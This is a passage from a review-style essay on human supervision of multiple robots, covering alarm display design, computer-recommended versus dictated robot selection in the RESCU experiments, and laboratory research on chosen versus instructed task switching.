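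Performance with a single alarm appears to have been less stable than the paper claims. The effect of reliability on the share of victims marked had p = .019 across all 48 people but p = .051 among the all-alarms operators alone, so the single-alarm operators must have contributed to the overall effect. If scores varied about equally in all four groups, and if the researchers did not correct the second p-value for multiple comparisons, the effect was roughly 70% as large with a single alarm as with all alarms. The figures for repairs give nearly the same result. With twelve people in a group, a difference has to be about 0.85 standard deviations to reach significance, so a test of the single-alarm operators alone could easily miss this smaller effect. Chien and colleagues report no test showing that reliability mattered more with one display than with the other on either measure.

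The single-alarm group seems to have repaired fewer robots when half the alarms were missing, which also suggests that its operators were using the panel rather than bypassing it. If they had ignored the alarms, they would have repaired about as many robots either way.

The click record is consistent with bypassing but doesn't establish it. Operators with a single alarm selected far fewer robots from the panel (p < .001) and more from the cameras (p = .044). However, an operator who noticed a victim in a robot's camera picture could select that robot from the all-alarms panel even if it was healthy, whereas an operator with a single alarm had to use the camera picture or the map. An operator could also read the alarm on the panel and then click that robot's picture, which the record would count as a camera selection. Like the 2014 papers, the 2018 paper doesn't report how often operators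 passed over the robot on the panel.

Single-alarm operators may have behaved so similarly at both levels of reliability because their display gave them little information about the other robots even when alarms were reliable. Suppose that two of the six robots are broken. With all alarms shown and 90% reliability, about one green tile in 20 belongs to a broken robot, so operators can mostly trust the green tiles. At 50% reliability it is one in five, and they have good reason to start checking the cameras. A single-alarm panel always leaves out at least one of the two broken robots, either because its alarm is waiting behind the other one or because it never reported its failure. About one in five of the robots not shown is broken at 90% reliability, and not quite one in four at 50%, so the operator has to watch the cameras in both cases. This simpler explanation would account for how well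 the display held up against missed alarms.

Chien and colleagues do not name either display as better overall. They suggest SJF for a fleet of street-sweeping robots, where easy repairs can reasonably go first, and the full list for surveillance robots, where the right choice may depend on circumstances such as the time of day.

### Warnings that draw attention away from the map

The explanation for the missed victims depends on the idea that a list of alarms draws attention away from other things. An experiment at Aalborg University provides some separate evidence for this. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, recruited 22 people, mostly students, to watch simulated robots follow planned paths across a map. Each person did four runs of two and a half minutes, with three or six robots and with or without warnings. The researchers excluded one participant who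 chose to watch without stepping in.

Every five seconds, one robot began to veer off its path. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already steered it back. In the sessions with warnings, as soon as a robot veered off, an orange icon appeared beside its name in a side list. Without warnings, participants had to notice the change of direction on the map, although a red icon still marked robots that had stopped.

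With six robots, the median number of complete stops was zero with warnings and two without (p = .016). Warnings cut the average reaction time to a straying robot by about 2.1 seconds with six robots (p < .001) and by 1.0 second with three (p = .020). Participants reacted more slowly with six robots than with three only when they had no warnings. They also rated the task as less demanding with warnings. However, warnings raised the game's score only slightly, by about 172 points out of a possible 9,000 with six robots.

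Each robot in the team of six went wrong half as often as those in the smaller team, so the total number of problems stayed the same. The experiment therefore tested how well people could watch more places at once, but not whether they could handle more failures.

In interviews, more than half the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back and stopped using it to monitor the team. One described dealing with a warning at once, then returning to the list to find that another robot had strayed in the meantime. Bahodi and colleagues concluded that explicit warnings can make people lose their overview of the whole team. Their evidence on where people looked comes from these interviews and performance records, not eye tracking. Six participants said they preferred to rely on the map even with warnings. The warnings in this experiment were accurate,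 so not watching the map did little harm, but it would have done more if half the warnings had been missing.

### False alarms and alerts that need no answer

False alarms may cause more trouble than misses on a single-alarm display. A false alarm at the top of the queue hides any genuine ones behind it until the operator has dealt with it, and SJF would move it to the front whenever the supposed fault was quick to repair. The "Dead" button would clear it, but would also stop that robot from reporting later failures. An operator with the full list could skip a doubtful alarm and take the next one. Chien and colleagues left the comparison of misses and false alarms to future work.

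Evidence from a different kind of aid suggests that the type of error matters. In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011), people managed four ground robots in a simulated military mission. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended changes to the robots' routes and was either 60% or 90% reliable. Its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. The type of error affected how well people detected targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation, all of which required scanning the display. An aid's percentage of correct reports is therefore not enough to predict how people will perform with it.

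An alert can also be accurate and still not worth answering. Some of the straying robots in the Aalborg experiment would have corrected themselves, yet 17 of the 21 participants said they tried to steer them back rather than wait. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an exploring robot to alert its operator only when help was likely to be useful. They used records of 134 simulated missions and a scoring rule that penalised alerts after which the robot made progress without help. The usual alternative is a fixed threshold, such as an alert whenever the robot has moved less than four centimetres in twelve seconds. In a test with a physical robot, the trained version made more progress per alert than the version with a fixed threshold, and operators reported a lower workload. Each operator had only one robot, however, so a needless alert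 could not hide an alert from another robot.

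## Robot selection by the operator, with advice, or by the computer

The experiments on search robots did not test a display that shows every alarm and recommends one. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) compared such a display with free choice by the operator and with selection by a computer. The recommendations came from a simulation of how operators and robots behave, which had predicted a large gain for operators who followed them. The gain did not appear, and the researchers concluded that such models should guide operators rather than dictate to them.

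### The search for tokens

The researchers used a simulated mission called RESCU (Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles). Each operator had eight minutes to get as many of the 22 tokens as possible out of a building. The robots started outside and mapped the building, which was a maze, as they went. Any robot still inside when time ran out was lost. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots lost.

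The operator worked with one robot at a time. To send a robot to a token, the operator dragged a marker to the token's location, and the robot planned its own route. When the robot arrived, the operator had to find a given city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying an object in a camera image. The operator then sent the robot to one of two exits. Crandall and Cummings (2007), who used the same mission, explain that six tokens were visible at the start and two more appeared each minute, so the operator could not plan the whole mission in advance.

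A yellow message appeared beside a robot's button when the robot had no destination, needed help with a token or, in the last minute, risked staying inside. The ordinary RESCU panel was thus an all-alarms display. The deadline made choosing harder than in the repair experiments, because a robot waiting outside for its next token needs quick attention early in the mission but none in the last minute.

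### Too many robots in the building

In the first study, 16 people each did the mission with two, four, six and eight robots, after three practice missions. Tokens collected peaked at about six robots, while robot losses kept rising with team size, so the best scores came with four to six. An operator with eight robots should be able to do at least as well as one with six by leaving two outside, but only three operators tried this.

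With eight robots, the average operator sent more than six into the building in the first minute. Operators kept sending robots in during the sixth and seventh minutes, when there was too little time to bring a token out. They spent the last minute ordering robots to leave, many without a token, and some didn't get out in time.

The drop in score between six and eight robots is less certain. These 16 people were one of four groups in a larger experiment, which Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009) describe in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. Across all 64 participants, teams of six and eight robots did not differ significantly in tokens collected (p = .663) or robots lost. The last-minute rush is therefore better evidence of misallocated attention than the drop in score is. In their 2007 study of 12 people, Crandall and Cummings also estimated that, as the team grew,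 operators less often picked the robot they would have picked under a near-optimal strategy.

### A model built from operators' logs

The rough limit on team size, neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one, worked badly in RESCU. Crandall and Cummings found that the estimate rose almost in step with the number of robots in the session used to calculate it. Operators with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened the neglect times. Operators with eight mostly left a robot alone until it arrived. Averages from a small team were therefore of little use for predicting those of a large one.

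The researchers' newer model kept full records of what had happened instead of averages. At each step, a log recorded which robot the operator was working with and the state of every robot. Suppose the operator works with robot 1 for three seconds, with no robot for two seconds, and then with robot 3, which is waiting for a destination. Six seconds after leaving robot 1, the operator returns to it. These events provide a record for each of the model's four parts.

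| Part of the model | What it describes | Record from the example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | How a robot's state changes while the operator works with it | Robot 1's states during the three seconds |
| Neglect | How a robot's state changes while it is left alone | Robot 1's states during the next six seconds |
| Switching | How long the operator takes to start on another robot | Two seconds |
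| Selection | Which robot the operator picks | One that is waiting for a destination |

The log doesn't show what the operator was doing during the two seconds. The operator may have been choosing a robot or just watching the map, and the model counts both as switching.

To simulate a mission, the computer draws a switching time from the records and lets all the robots carry on for that long. It then draws the robot to be served and an interaction record for that robot, while the others carry on. When the interaction ends, it draws a neglect record for the robot and starts again with a new switching time, until the eight minutes are up. At each draw, the computer is more likely to pick records from similar situations at a similar point in the mission. The researchers ran the simulation 5,000 times and averaged the results.

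The simulation reproduced the results of the sessions it was built from quite well. Predicting the results of the other three groups in the 64-person experiment, which had extra help, was a better test. One group had software that suggested cities on the map and shortened the search by about five seconds. When Crandall and colleagues shortened the search in the interaction records and changed nothing else, the predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval for every team size. The predictions were nearly as good for a group whose robots chose their own destinations if the operator did not step in within 15 seconds. In that group, however, two-robot teams lost more robots than predicted, perhaps because operators trusted the robots to leave in time.

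So the researchers had some reason to trust the model. But they warned in the 2009 paper that it would probably fail for changes that affected operators' workload, trust or situation awareness. Choosing robots on the operator's behalf could affect all three.

### A priority order for each minute

The researchers looked for a better way to allocate attention by keeping the interaction, neglect and switching records and replacing only the selections. The simulation could then estimate what the same operators would have scored if they had picked robots by a different rule. This assumes that a new rule would not change interaction, neglect or switching.

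The number of possible rules is infinite, so the researchers simplified. They sorted robots into five groups, according to what the operator could usefully do with them:

- *Assign*: outside the building or nearly out, and in need of a new destination.
- *Pick up*: at a token or nearly there.
- *Idle*: standing still inside the building, but not at a token.
- *Reroute*: moving, but probably not by the shortest path, or towards a poor choice of token.
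- *Good progress*: moving well towards a sensible destination.

A rule consisted of one priority order for each of the eight minutes. Robots making good progress always came last, so the other four groups could be ordered in 24 ways each minute. That made 24 to the eighth power, or about 110 billion, possible rules, far too many to simulate one by one.

The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on natural selection. It started with 35 rules and estimated a score for each by simulation. The best two survived unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm filled the other places with altered copies of the old rules, choosing those with high scores more often. Half the alterations were mutations, which change part of a rule at random, and half were crossovers, which combine parts of two rules. Scores tend to improve over many generations, but the best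 rule found is not guaranteed to be the best possible.

Crandall and Cummings (2008), in a project report also titled *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, give the rule that came out for eight robots:

| Minute | Priority, from first to last |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reroute, assign, idle, pick up |
| 2 | Idle, assign, pick up, reroute |
| 3 | Pick up, idle, reroute, assign |
| 4 | Assign, idle, pick up, reroute |
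| 5 | Idle, pick up, assign, reroute |
| 6 | Reroute, idle, pick up, assign |
| 7 | Idle, reroute, pick up, assign |
| 8 | Idle, pick up, reroute, assign |

Parts of this ordering make good sense. In the last three minutes, sending more robots into the building ranks last, which addresses the operators' main mistake. In the middle of the mission, rerouting mostly ranks below jobs that robots can't do for themselves.

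Other parts are odd. Assigning destinations is the lowest priority in minute three and the highest in minute four. In minute one, an operator who is still sending robots in is supposed to stop whenever one of them could use a better route, and the researchers admitted they did not know why this would help. Some of these jumps may be accidents of the search. The order of two groups hardly matters in a minute when one is nearly empty, so very different rules can have nearly the same predicted score. An operator who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which parts matter.

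For a team of eight, the simulation predicted that following the rule would collect more than one extra token per mission and more than halve the number of robots lost, raising the score by nearly three points. Crandall and colleagues tested how much this result depended on their simplifications. Dividing the mission into more than eight periods brought little improvement. The rule stayed best when they halved or doubled the switching time, or changed the value of a robot relative to a token, but not when they greatly changed the time needed to find a city. All these checks used the same simulation, so they could not reveal a mistake in the records.

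### Manual, Guided and Auto

For the second study the researchers recruited 12 new people, aged 19 to 32, none of whom had used RESCU before. Each supervised eight robots in three versions of the interface, in varying order, with a practice mission before each test mission.

In *Manual*, the operator selected a robot by clicking its button on the ordinary panel. *Guided* worked the same way but highlighted the recommended robots in orange. In *Auto*, the operator pressed a "Next" button and the computer selected a robot from the highest-priority group that had any members, choosing at random if the group had several. Guided is comparable to an alarm display that advises the operator, and Auto to one that dictates the choice.

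With Auto, unlike with a single-alarm display, operators still had a map showing every robot and could decide when to leave one. They therefore lost much less information, and the computer chose their next robot without pulling them away from unfinished work. Comparing Manual with Auto thus comes closer to isolating the loss of choice, although Auto also changed the order in which robots got attention.

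In Auto, the computer chose the robot, but an operator could untick a box beside a robot to stop the computer from recommending it for a while. Three of the 12 operators did so. Some of the others told the researchers afterwards that they would have used the box if they had remembered how.

| Measure | Manual | Guided | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selections that matched the model's priorities (chance: 30%) | About 50% | About 60% | Over 95% |
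| Interaction time compared with Manual | – | About 0.6 s longer | About 1.6 s longer |
| Participants who liked it most | – | 8 of 12 | – |
| Participants who liked it least | – | – | 8 of 12 |

Scores did not differ significantly among the three versions (p = .609). The average was lowest in Auto, where operators almost always followed the supposedly best rule.

Advice slightly influenced operators' selections. From the fourth minute on, operators matched the model's priorities 10 to 20 percentage points more often in Guided than in Manual, but their selections otherwise followed the same pattern over time. Three-quarters of the participants did not think the recommendations were ideal or important. One found them "confusing" and ignored them. Several others said the highlighting had sometimes drawn their attention to a robot they would have missed, which suggests that some used it as an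 extra alarm rather than as a ranking.

After each mission, participants rated their mental workload from one to five. They gave lower ratings in Auto than in Manual (p = .020) or Guided (p = .002). A single question is less detailed than NASA-TLX, but the result is in the direction that designers of such aids hope for. The overall test gave a smaller chi-squared value (6.98) than the comparison of Auto with Guided (9.84). That can't happen if both come from the same model and the same kind of test, so the researchers must have calculated them in different ways.

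### Why the predicted gain did not appear

A computer upgrade between the two studies unintentionally made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive. Operators could now move around the map faster, and their average time to find a city fell from 20 to 15 seconds. The city-suggesting software had saved about as much time, and the model had predicted that this saving would raise the score of a team of eight by 26%. The change in the scroll wheel therefore made the original predictions useless.

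But the mouse can't by itself explain why Auto failed to beat Manual, because it was equally fast in both. It may have contributed indirectly, since operators who finish each job sooner have fewer robots waiting, and the order of service then matters less. When Crandall and colleagues put the new search times into the model, the recommended rule still came out best. The corrected model still predicted significantly more tokens than operators collected in Auto, and less than half as many lost robots.

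The researchers traced part of the remaining error to interaction times. In Auto, operators spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than the model assumed, apparently because they had to work out what was happening with a robot they had not picked. In Manual, an operator who clicks on a robot has usually just looked at it and already has an action in mind.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Over eight minutes, an operator who is always busy can complete 48 services if each takes 10 seconds, but only about 41 if each takes 11.6 seconds. If a token needs two or three services, the operator loses two or three tokens, which is about as much as the whole predicted gain. If each service took 20 seconds to begin with, adding the same 1.6 seconds would cause only about a quarter of that loss.

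The example leaves out the time saved by not having to choose. If operators in Manual spent 1.6 seconds longer than those in Auto deciding where to go next, the two conditions would take the same total time. Some of the extra interaction time in Auto may be spent getting oriented, which operators in Manual do before clicking. Crandall and colleagues do not report switching times for the second study, so the net effect on time per robot is unknown. They also do not report a significance test for the differences in interaction time.

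The delay may also have been longer than average for some robots. Agreement with the model rose from about 50% in Manual to over 95% in Auto, so Auto changed at least 45% of selections. If only those selections took longer, each took up to three and a half seconds more. A delay of that size could easily have gone unnoticed in the search-and-rescue experiments with single-alarm displays.

When the researchers gave the model the interaction times they had observed in Auto, its predictions for tokens and lost robots fell well within the 95% confidence intervals. This supports their explanation, but the test is lenient because the intervals are wide with only 12 people. The earlier prediction for lost robots also fell within its interval, even though it was less than half the observed number.

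Another explanation is that the rule was never as good as predicted. The genetic algorithm searched for the rule with the highest predicted score, using records from only 16 eight-robot missions. Such a search tends to favour rules that happen to fit the quirks of those records, which inflates the winning rule's predicted score. Crandall and colleagues gave this danger as a reason for not dividing the mission more finely. The rule also treated all robots in a group alike. Late in the mission, an idle robot next to an exit and an idle robot deep in the maze need very different commands and amounts of time, and an operator can see this on the map. Auto chose at random within a group, so it could send the operator to the wrong robot.

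### Whether models should guide or dictate

Crandall and colleagues concluded that models which compute and dictate the best use of an operator's attention are likely to fail in time-critical work, but that models which guide attention are still necessary. They stated both conclusions more strongly than the evidence supports.

The comparison of scores is weak evidence for or against an effect of the interface. The 12 people produced 36 scores, and the reported test, F(2, 33), treats these as coming from 36 different people. A test that accounted for the repeated measures would have 2 and 22 degrees of freedom. If some people were better at RESCU in every version, as seems likely, the reported test counted those differences as noise and was less able to detect an effect of the interface. Practice added more noise, because performance in the 2009 paper levelled off only after three practice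 sessions, and people in the second study did their first test mission after two. Varying the order of the interfaces spreads the practice effect evenly across them but doesn't remove it.

Even with the right test, a study of 12 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The study would probably have missed a moderate difference between Auto and Manual in either direction. The result is evidence against the model's prediction of a large gain, but it doesn't show that having the computer choose the robot lowers the score.

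It also does not show that advice raises the score, because Guided was not significantly better than Manual. The claim that operators need such guidance therefore rests mostly on the mistakes people made in the first study. Those mistakes show people could have done better, but a simple reminder to stop sending robots in after the fifth minute might have prevented many of them.

The participants' preferences are clearer. Eight of the 12 ranked Guided first, and if people had ranked the three versions at random, at least that many would have done so only about 2% of the time. Many said Auto frustrated them because they could not select the robot they wanted. Crandall and colleagues note a similar finding by Ruff and colleagues, that people supervising simulated drones preferred aids that ask for consent.

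Yet the same people reported the lowest workload in Auto. People can dislike being directed and still find it easier, and in an eight-minute mission neither reaction is obviously more important. Over a long shift, lower workload might reduce fatigue, or growing irritation might lead operators to work around the system. The paper suggests that dictating to operators could do substantial harm in safety-critical work over long periods. That worry is reasonable, but the study can't support it because nobody used Auto for more than two missions.

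The researchers' best argument for guidance, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that the operator can ignore a bad recommendation. Models of complex systems will sometimes be wrong, and the people who run them may not notice, as happened with the mouse wheel. If the computer dictates instead, its errors directly determine what the operator does.

This argument assumes that operators can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and the evidence for that is weak. In 2008, Crandall and Cummings wrote that many participants had correctly worked out that the recommended rule was not optimal. By 2011, the corrected model still ranked the rule best, and the claim no longer appeared. The selections in Guided also show little sign of careful judgment. If operators had accepted good advice and rejected bad, agreement might have risen sharply in some minutes and hardly at all in others. After the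 third minute it rose by a fairly similar amount throughout, which looks more like a general tendency to choose whatever was highlighted.

On balance, the study gives good reason not to install a system like Auto based on a simulation alone. The simulation left out how operators would react to Auto, and that reaction was large enough to matter, at least in the researchers' own model. They left predicting such reactions to future work. The preference for Guided is a fair reason to choose advice when scores are similar, but a designer who cared most about workload could use the same results to argue for Auto.

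## Laboratory tests of chosen and instructed task switches

If people switch tasks more slowly when told to than when they choose to, that could explain why operators spent about 1.6 seconds longer on robots the computer had picked for them, and why single-alarm displays did worse than predicted in the search-and-rescue experiments. Lewis and colleagues took this idea from laboratory psychology, where researchers have compared the two kinds of switch directly since 2005. Chosen switches do tend to slow people less, but the difference is a fraction of a second, and much of it seems to come from reading the instruction.

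### How psychologists measure a switch cost

In a typical experiment, a person sees one digit at a time and judges either whether it is odd or even, or whether it is higher or lower than 5. A trial is a repeat if the task is the same as on the previous trial, and a switch if it is different. The switch cost is the average reaction time on switch trials minus the average on repeat trials. A short made-up run shows the calculation:

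| Trial | Digit | Task | Type | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Odd or even | Not counted | – |
| 2 | 4 | Odd or even | Repeat | 780 ms |
| 3 | 8 | High or low | Switch | 1,010 ms |
| 4 | 3 | High or low | Repeat | 820 ms |
| 5 | 6 | Odd or even | Switch | 990 ms |
| 6 | 1 | Odd or even | Repeat | 800 ms |

The switch trials average 1,000 milliseconds and the repeat trials 800, so the switch cost is 200 milliseconds. Real experiments use hundreds of trials per person and also compare errors.

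Lewis and colleagues relied on a review by Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010), *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, which describes several ways to determine which task comes next. The order may be fixed in advance, a cue may appear before every digit or only now and then, or people may choose for themselves. When cues appear only now and then, people slow down after a cue even if it tells them to continue the same task, an effect called a restart cost.

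Kiesel and colleagues report robust switch costs even when people decide for themselves when to switch. This finding shows only that choosing doesn't remove the cost, so it can't support the robot researchers' explanation by itself. Supporting that explanation requires comparing people who choose when to switch with people who follow instructions.

### Letting people choose the task

Arrington and Logan (2004) introduced the free-choice procedure in *The Cost of a Voluntary Task Switch*. They recruited 17 people at Vanderbilt University and analysed the data of 12, after dropping two for low accuracy and three for switching too rarely. Participants judged each digit as odd or even with one hand, or as high or low with the other, so each key press showed which task they had chosen. They were told to do each task about half the time, in a random order, as if a coin flip decided. Each person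 completed 480 trials. The next digit appeared 100 milliseconds after the last response in half the trials and 1,000 milliseconds after it in the other half.

Responses took 998 milliseconds when people switched tasks and 798 when they repeated one. Switching slowed responses by 310 milliseconds when the next digit came quickly and by 94 when people had a second to prepare. People also repeated tasks more often than the 50% expected by chance, on 68% of trials with the short interval and 60% with the long one. Excluding the three people who hardly ever switched probably made this bias look smaller than it was. Afterwards, half the participants wrote down imaginary coin flips and repeated the previous result only 37% of the time. They evidently did not think that random sequences contain many repeats, so Arrington and Logan suggested that they had repeated tasks to avoid the delay of switching.

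This experiment had no instructed group. Arrington and Logan (2005), in *Voluntary Task Switching*, included an instructed group in three experiments and found smaller switch costs when people chose to switch than when a cue told them to. In one comparison, the instructed group had to learn which colours stood for which task, while the choosers saw random colours. More time before the digit appeared reduced the switch cost for the choosers but not for the instructed group.

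Three further experiments separated the time people took to choose a task from the time they took to switch to it. When participants pressed a key to indicate their choice before the digit appeared, extra waiting time only slightly reduced the slowdown from switching tasks. Some of the time attributed to switching in the free-choice procedure was apparently spent choosing.

### Why a chosen switch may look cheaper

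In most experiments with cues, the cue changes whenever the task does. The measured switch cost then includes the time to read the new cue, which people who choose their own tasks don't need. Masson and Carruthers (2014), in *Control processes in voluntary and explicitly cued task switching*, separated cue changes from task changes by using two colours as cues for each task, so that the colour could change while the task stayed the same.

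In one experiment, 36 students chose a task by pressing a button, saw a frame in one of that task's colours, and then saw the digit after either 150 or 1,200 milliseconds. Each student had a partner in a second group of 36, who received the same tasks, colours and waiting times but relied on the colour to know which task to do. A change of colour alone added 175 milliseconds to the partners' response times at the short interval and 20 at the long one. It had no clear effect on the choosers. A change of task added a further 103 milliseconds on average, and the data favoured an equal delay in the two groups by about six to one.

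With only one colour per task, the same experiment would have shown an instructed switch adding roughly 280 milliseconds to the response time at the short interval and a chosen switch adding about 100. With 1.2 seconds to read the colour, the difference between them would have shrunk to about 20 milliseconds. A robot alarm stays on the screen much longer than 1.2 seconds, but it also takes longer to understand than a coloured frame.

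People who choose their own switches might also make them mostly when they are ready. Suppose a switch adds 100 milliseconds when a person is ready and 300 when not, and that people are ready half the time. Instructed switches will then add 200 milliseconds on average. Someone who makes three-quarters of their switches when ready will average 150, without being any faster at a given switch. The matched pairs are evidence against this explanation. The choosers decided when to press the button and their partners had to follow someone else's timing, yet changing tasks slowed both groups by about the same amount. But the choosers had instructions to pick at random, which left them little room to wait until they were ready.

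Longman, Lavric and Monsell, in *Self-paced preparation for a task switch eliminates attentional inertia*, found that a switch cost remained even when people prepared at their own pace. Self-pacing did remove attentional inertia, the tendency to keep attending to whatever the last task required. This benefit may matter more to an operator facing eight camera pictures than to a student facing one digit.

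Choosing may also help because a person can start preparing as soon as they decide, whereas someone following instructions must wait for the cue. The drop from 310 to 94 milliseconds in Arrington and Logan's first experiment fits this, since the longer interval gave people time to decide and prepare. However, Masson and Carruthers found that preparation was unreliable. Among the fastest fifth of responses, changing task added only 24 milliseconds at the long interval, compared with 86 at the short one, but it added more among slower responses. They concluded that people in both groups sometimes prepare fully for a switch but often fail to, even with plenty of time.

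Masson and Carruthers inferred that chosen and instructed switches rely on the same mental process. Kleinsorge and Scheil (2015), in *Effects of reducing the number of candidate tasks in voluntary task switching*, reported a result that casts some doubt on this. They cut the number of possible tasks from four to two just before people chose. A similar reduction had made switching easier in an earlier experiment with cues, but this one did not help people who chose their own task. Kleinsorge and Scheil took this to suggest that on-screen cues and people's own decisions work differently.

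The habit of repeating tasks can also save time simply by reducing the number of switches. At Arrington and Logan's short interval, people switched on about 32 trials in 100 rather than the 50 expected by chance. Each switch added 310 milliseconds, so they lost about 10 seconds per 100 trials instead of 15.5. *Scaling of the Parameters for Cost Balancing in Self-Organized Task Switching* (2021) treats the habit as a possible strategy for avoiding effort, noting that people switch rarely when they aren't asked to choose tasks at random, and more often when switching earns a reward.

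Repeating a task can also distort the measured slowdown from switching. In some experiments, people slow down over a long run of the same task, which raises the average response time for repeats and shrinks the difference between repeats and switches. Arrington and Logan found a small slowdown of this kind, with responses 18 milliseconds slower just before a switch than just after one.

These explanations have different implications for the design of alarm displays. If instructed switches take longer because operators have to read the cue, a clearer alarm should remove most of the extra time. If operators who choose their own order gain by waiting for a good moment or grouping similar jobs, they do finish sooner, and dictating the order would remove that advantage even if choosing doesn't make the mental switch itself faster.

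### Recent evidence

Some areas of this research still include few studies of free choice. *A systematic review of task-switching in healthy older adults* (2026) covered 85 studies, only two of which let people switch voluntarily.

*Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load* (2026), a study of bilingual speakers, supports the original difference. Switching languages slowed speakers about two and a half times as much on cue as by choice, according to its statistical estimates. Extra mental load slowed people down when they followed cues (p < .001) but had no significant overall effect when they chose (p = .158). If that holds for robot operators, instructions would hurt most when an operator is already busy, which is the opposite of what Lewis and colleagues expected. But a bilingual speaker who is free to choose can use whichever word comes to mind first, and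 load still slowed chosen switches into the speaker's first language.

### From digits to robots

The laboratory difference is too small to explain the robot results directly. Operators with the FIFO display completed about 16 repairs in a 15-minute session. If each instruction had delayed them by an extra 175 milliseconds, the largest cue effect that Masson and Carruthers found, they would have lost less than three seconds. But they finished two fewer repairs than operators who saw all the alarms, and two repairs took that faster group more than a minute and a half on average.

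So if loss of choice slows operators, it must do so through something that takes longer, most likely rebuilding their picture of a scene. The digit tasks have no scene to rebuild, because the person already knows the rule and everything else is on the screen. An operator who picks a robot may do part of the rebuilding while choosing, as seems to have happened in Crandall and colleagues' experiment. This resembles early preparation in the laboratory, but on a scale of seconds.

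Choosing may also be more valuable with robots than in the laboratory. *Effort in Multitasking* (2017) points out that people in free-choice experiments pick a task without knowing which problem they will get, and that the problem they pass over doesn't wait for them. They can't choose the easier problem or put off the harder one. A stuck robot, however, remains stuck, and an operator who sees the full list can compare it with the others.

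In their introduction, Lewis and colleagues suggested that operators who choose their own tasks might avoid damaging interruptions and exploit what successive tasks have in common. Their single-alarm panel removed much of the opportunity to exploit similarities between tasks. It interfered less with avoiding interruptions, because the operator could still finish marking a victim before responding. The readiness explanation therefore fits their display less well than a system that took over the screen would.

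In their 2006 paper *Human Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman looked for switch costs in vehicle control. People who controlled several simulated vehicles lost time when they changed strategies, but they lost less with an interface that let them delegate flexibly than with one that allowed only fixed control. This suggests that switch costs occur outside digit tasks and that the interface affects them. The study didn't test who should choose the next vehicle, because the switches were between strategies.

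In a University of Waterloo study, *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) asked 39 people to watch recorded video from either four or nine robots and report any that stopped, circled or turned from side to side. Each person did this three times for two minutes: once without interruptions, once with notifications that led to questions about a possibly faulty robot, and once with notifications that led to a message they had to retype.

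Interruptions did not significantly affect the share of faults people reported (p = .81) or how quickly they reported them (p = .95). Both the robot questions (p = .007) and the messages (p < .001) raised NASA-TLX workload scores, and the messages raised them more. With nine robots, the increase from the robot questions alone was not significant (p = .115).

The response-time result offers limited reassurance. If a robot went wrong during an interruption, Dahiya and colleagues started the clock only when the participant returned to monitoring, which leaves out the time a real robot would have spent waiting. The measure should still have caught a delay in regaining an overview, but two minutes allows only a few interruptions, and a robot going in circles is easy to spot. Participants also had more work to do in the interrupted sessions, which could have raised their workload scores regardless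 of switching. Since every extra task came from a notification, the study can't show whether people would have coped better with tasks they had chosen.

### An experiment to separate lost choice from lost information

Researchers could separate the two losses by showing operators every alarm while the system assigns the next robot. Four versions of the display would be enough:

| Version | Alarms shown | Who picks the next robot |
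|---|---|---|
| Free | All | Operator |
| Assigned | All | System |
| Assigned, others hidden | One | System |
| Assigned with notice | All, with the next robot marked during the current repair | System |

If losing the choice slows operators down, they should do worse in the assigned version than in the free one. If missing information is the cause, they should do about equally well in those two versions and worse only when the other alarms are hidden. The version with notice tests whether preparing early helps. If it removes most of the performance loss, a system could dictate the order with little effect on performance, as long as it announced each robot ahead of time.

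All repairs should take about the same time, as in the first search-and-rescue experiment, so that harm from a poor repair order is not mistaken for harm from being directed. Operators who choose freely might still gain an advantage by picking robots that are close together. Masson and Carruthers handled this kind of problem by giving each instructed person a sequence that a chooser had produced. With robots, a copied sequence would soon send the operator to one that hadn't failed yet, so the system would instead have to follow a rule fitted to free operators' choices.

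The researchers should measure the time from when an operator leaves one robot until the next one is working again. This includes the time spent deciding and getting oriented, in either order. They should also record how often operators work on a robot other than the assigned one, because a trial can't test the effect of an assignment that the operator ignores.

Such an experiment would need far more people than the earlier ones had. Researchers would need about 50 people, each using every display, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in victim delay as large as the one between the all-alarms and FIFO displays in the first search-and-rescue experiment. If lost choice and lost information each accounted for half of that gap, they would need about 200 people to have the same chance of detecting either effect.

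## Why operators leave a decision aid unused

Lewis and colleagues drew on the engineer Alex Kirlik when they suggested that operators had left the single-alarm display unused. Kirlik argued that ignoring an aid that works can be the best policy. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991), which became a journal article in 1993, examined why people flying a simulated helicopter had not used its autopilot as the designers intended.

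Psychologists have also suggested that operators may trust their own skill more than the aid, resist being told what to do, or want at least a small say in the result. The reason matters because a faster interface would help with the problem Kirlik described but do little for an operator who resents the advice.

### An autopilot that nobody used as planned

In the helicopter task, an operator flew a scout for 30 minutes over 100 square miles of partly forested land, earning points by collecting cargo and engaging enemy craft. The operator also commanded four other helicopters by typing instructions into a text editor. Most instructions were routine, but some were for emergencies, when a delay made the operator more likely to lose the affected helicopter for the rest of the session.

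The operator could fly the scout with a joystick or use the autopilot. To engage the autopilot, the operator moved a cursor to a destination on the map and pressed a button, and the autopilot then steered around the trees by itself. Its top speed was only 75% of the manual top speed, and it used more fuel. If nobody was flying, the scout coasted to a stop without losing height, so typing slowed the operator's progress but didn't cause a crash.

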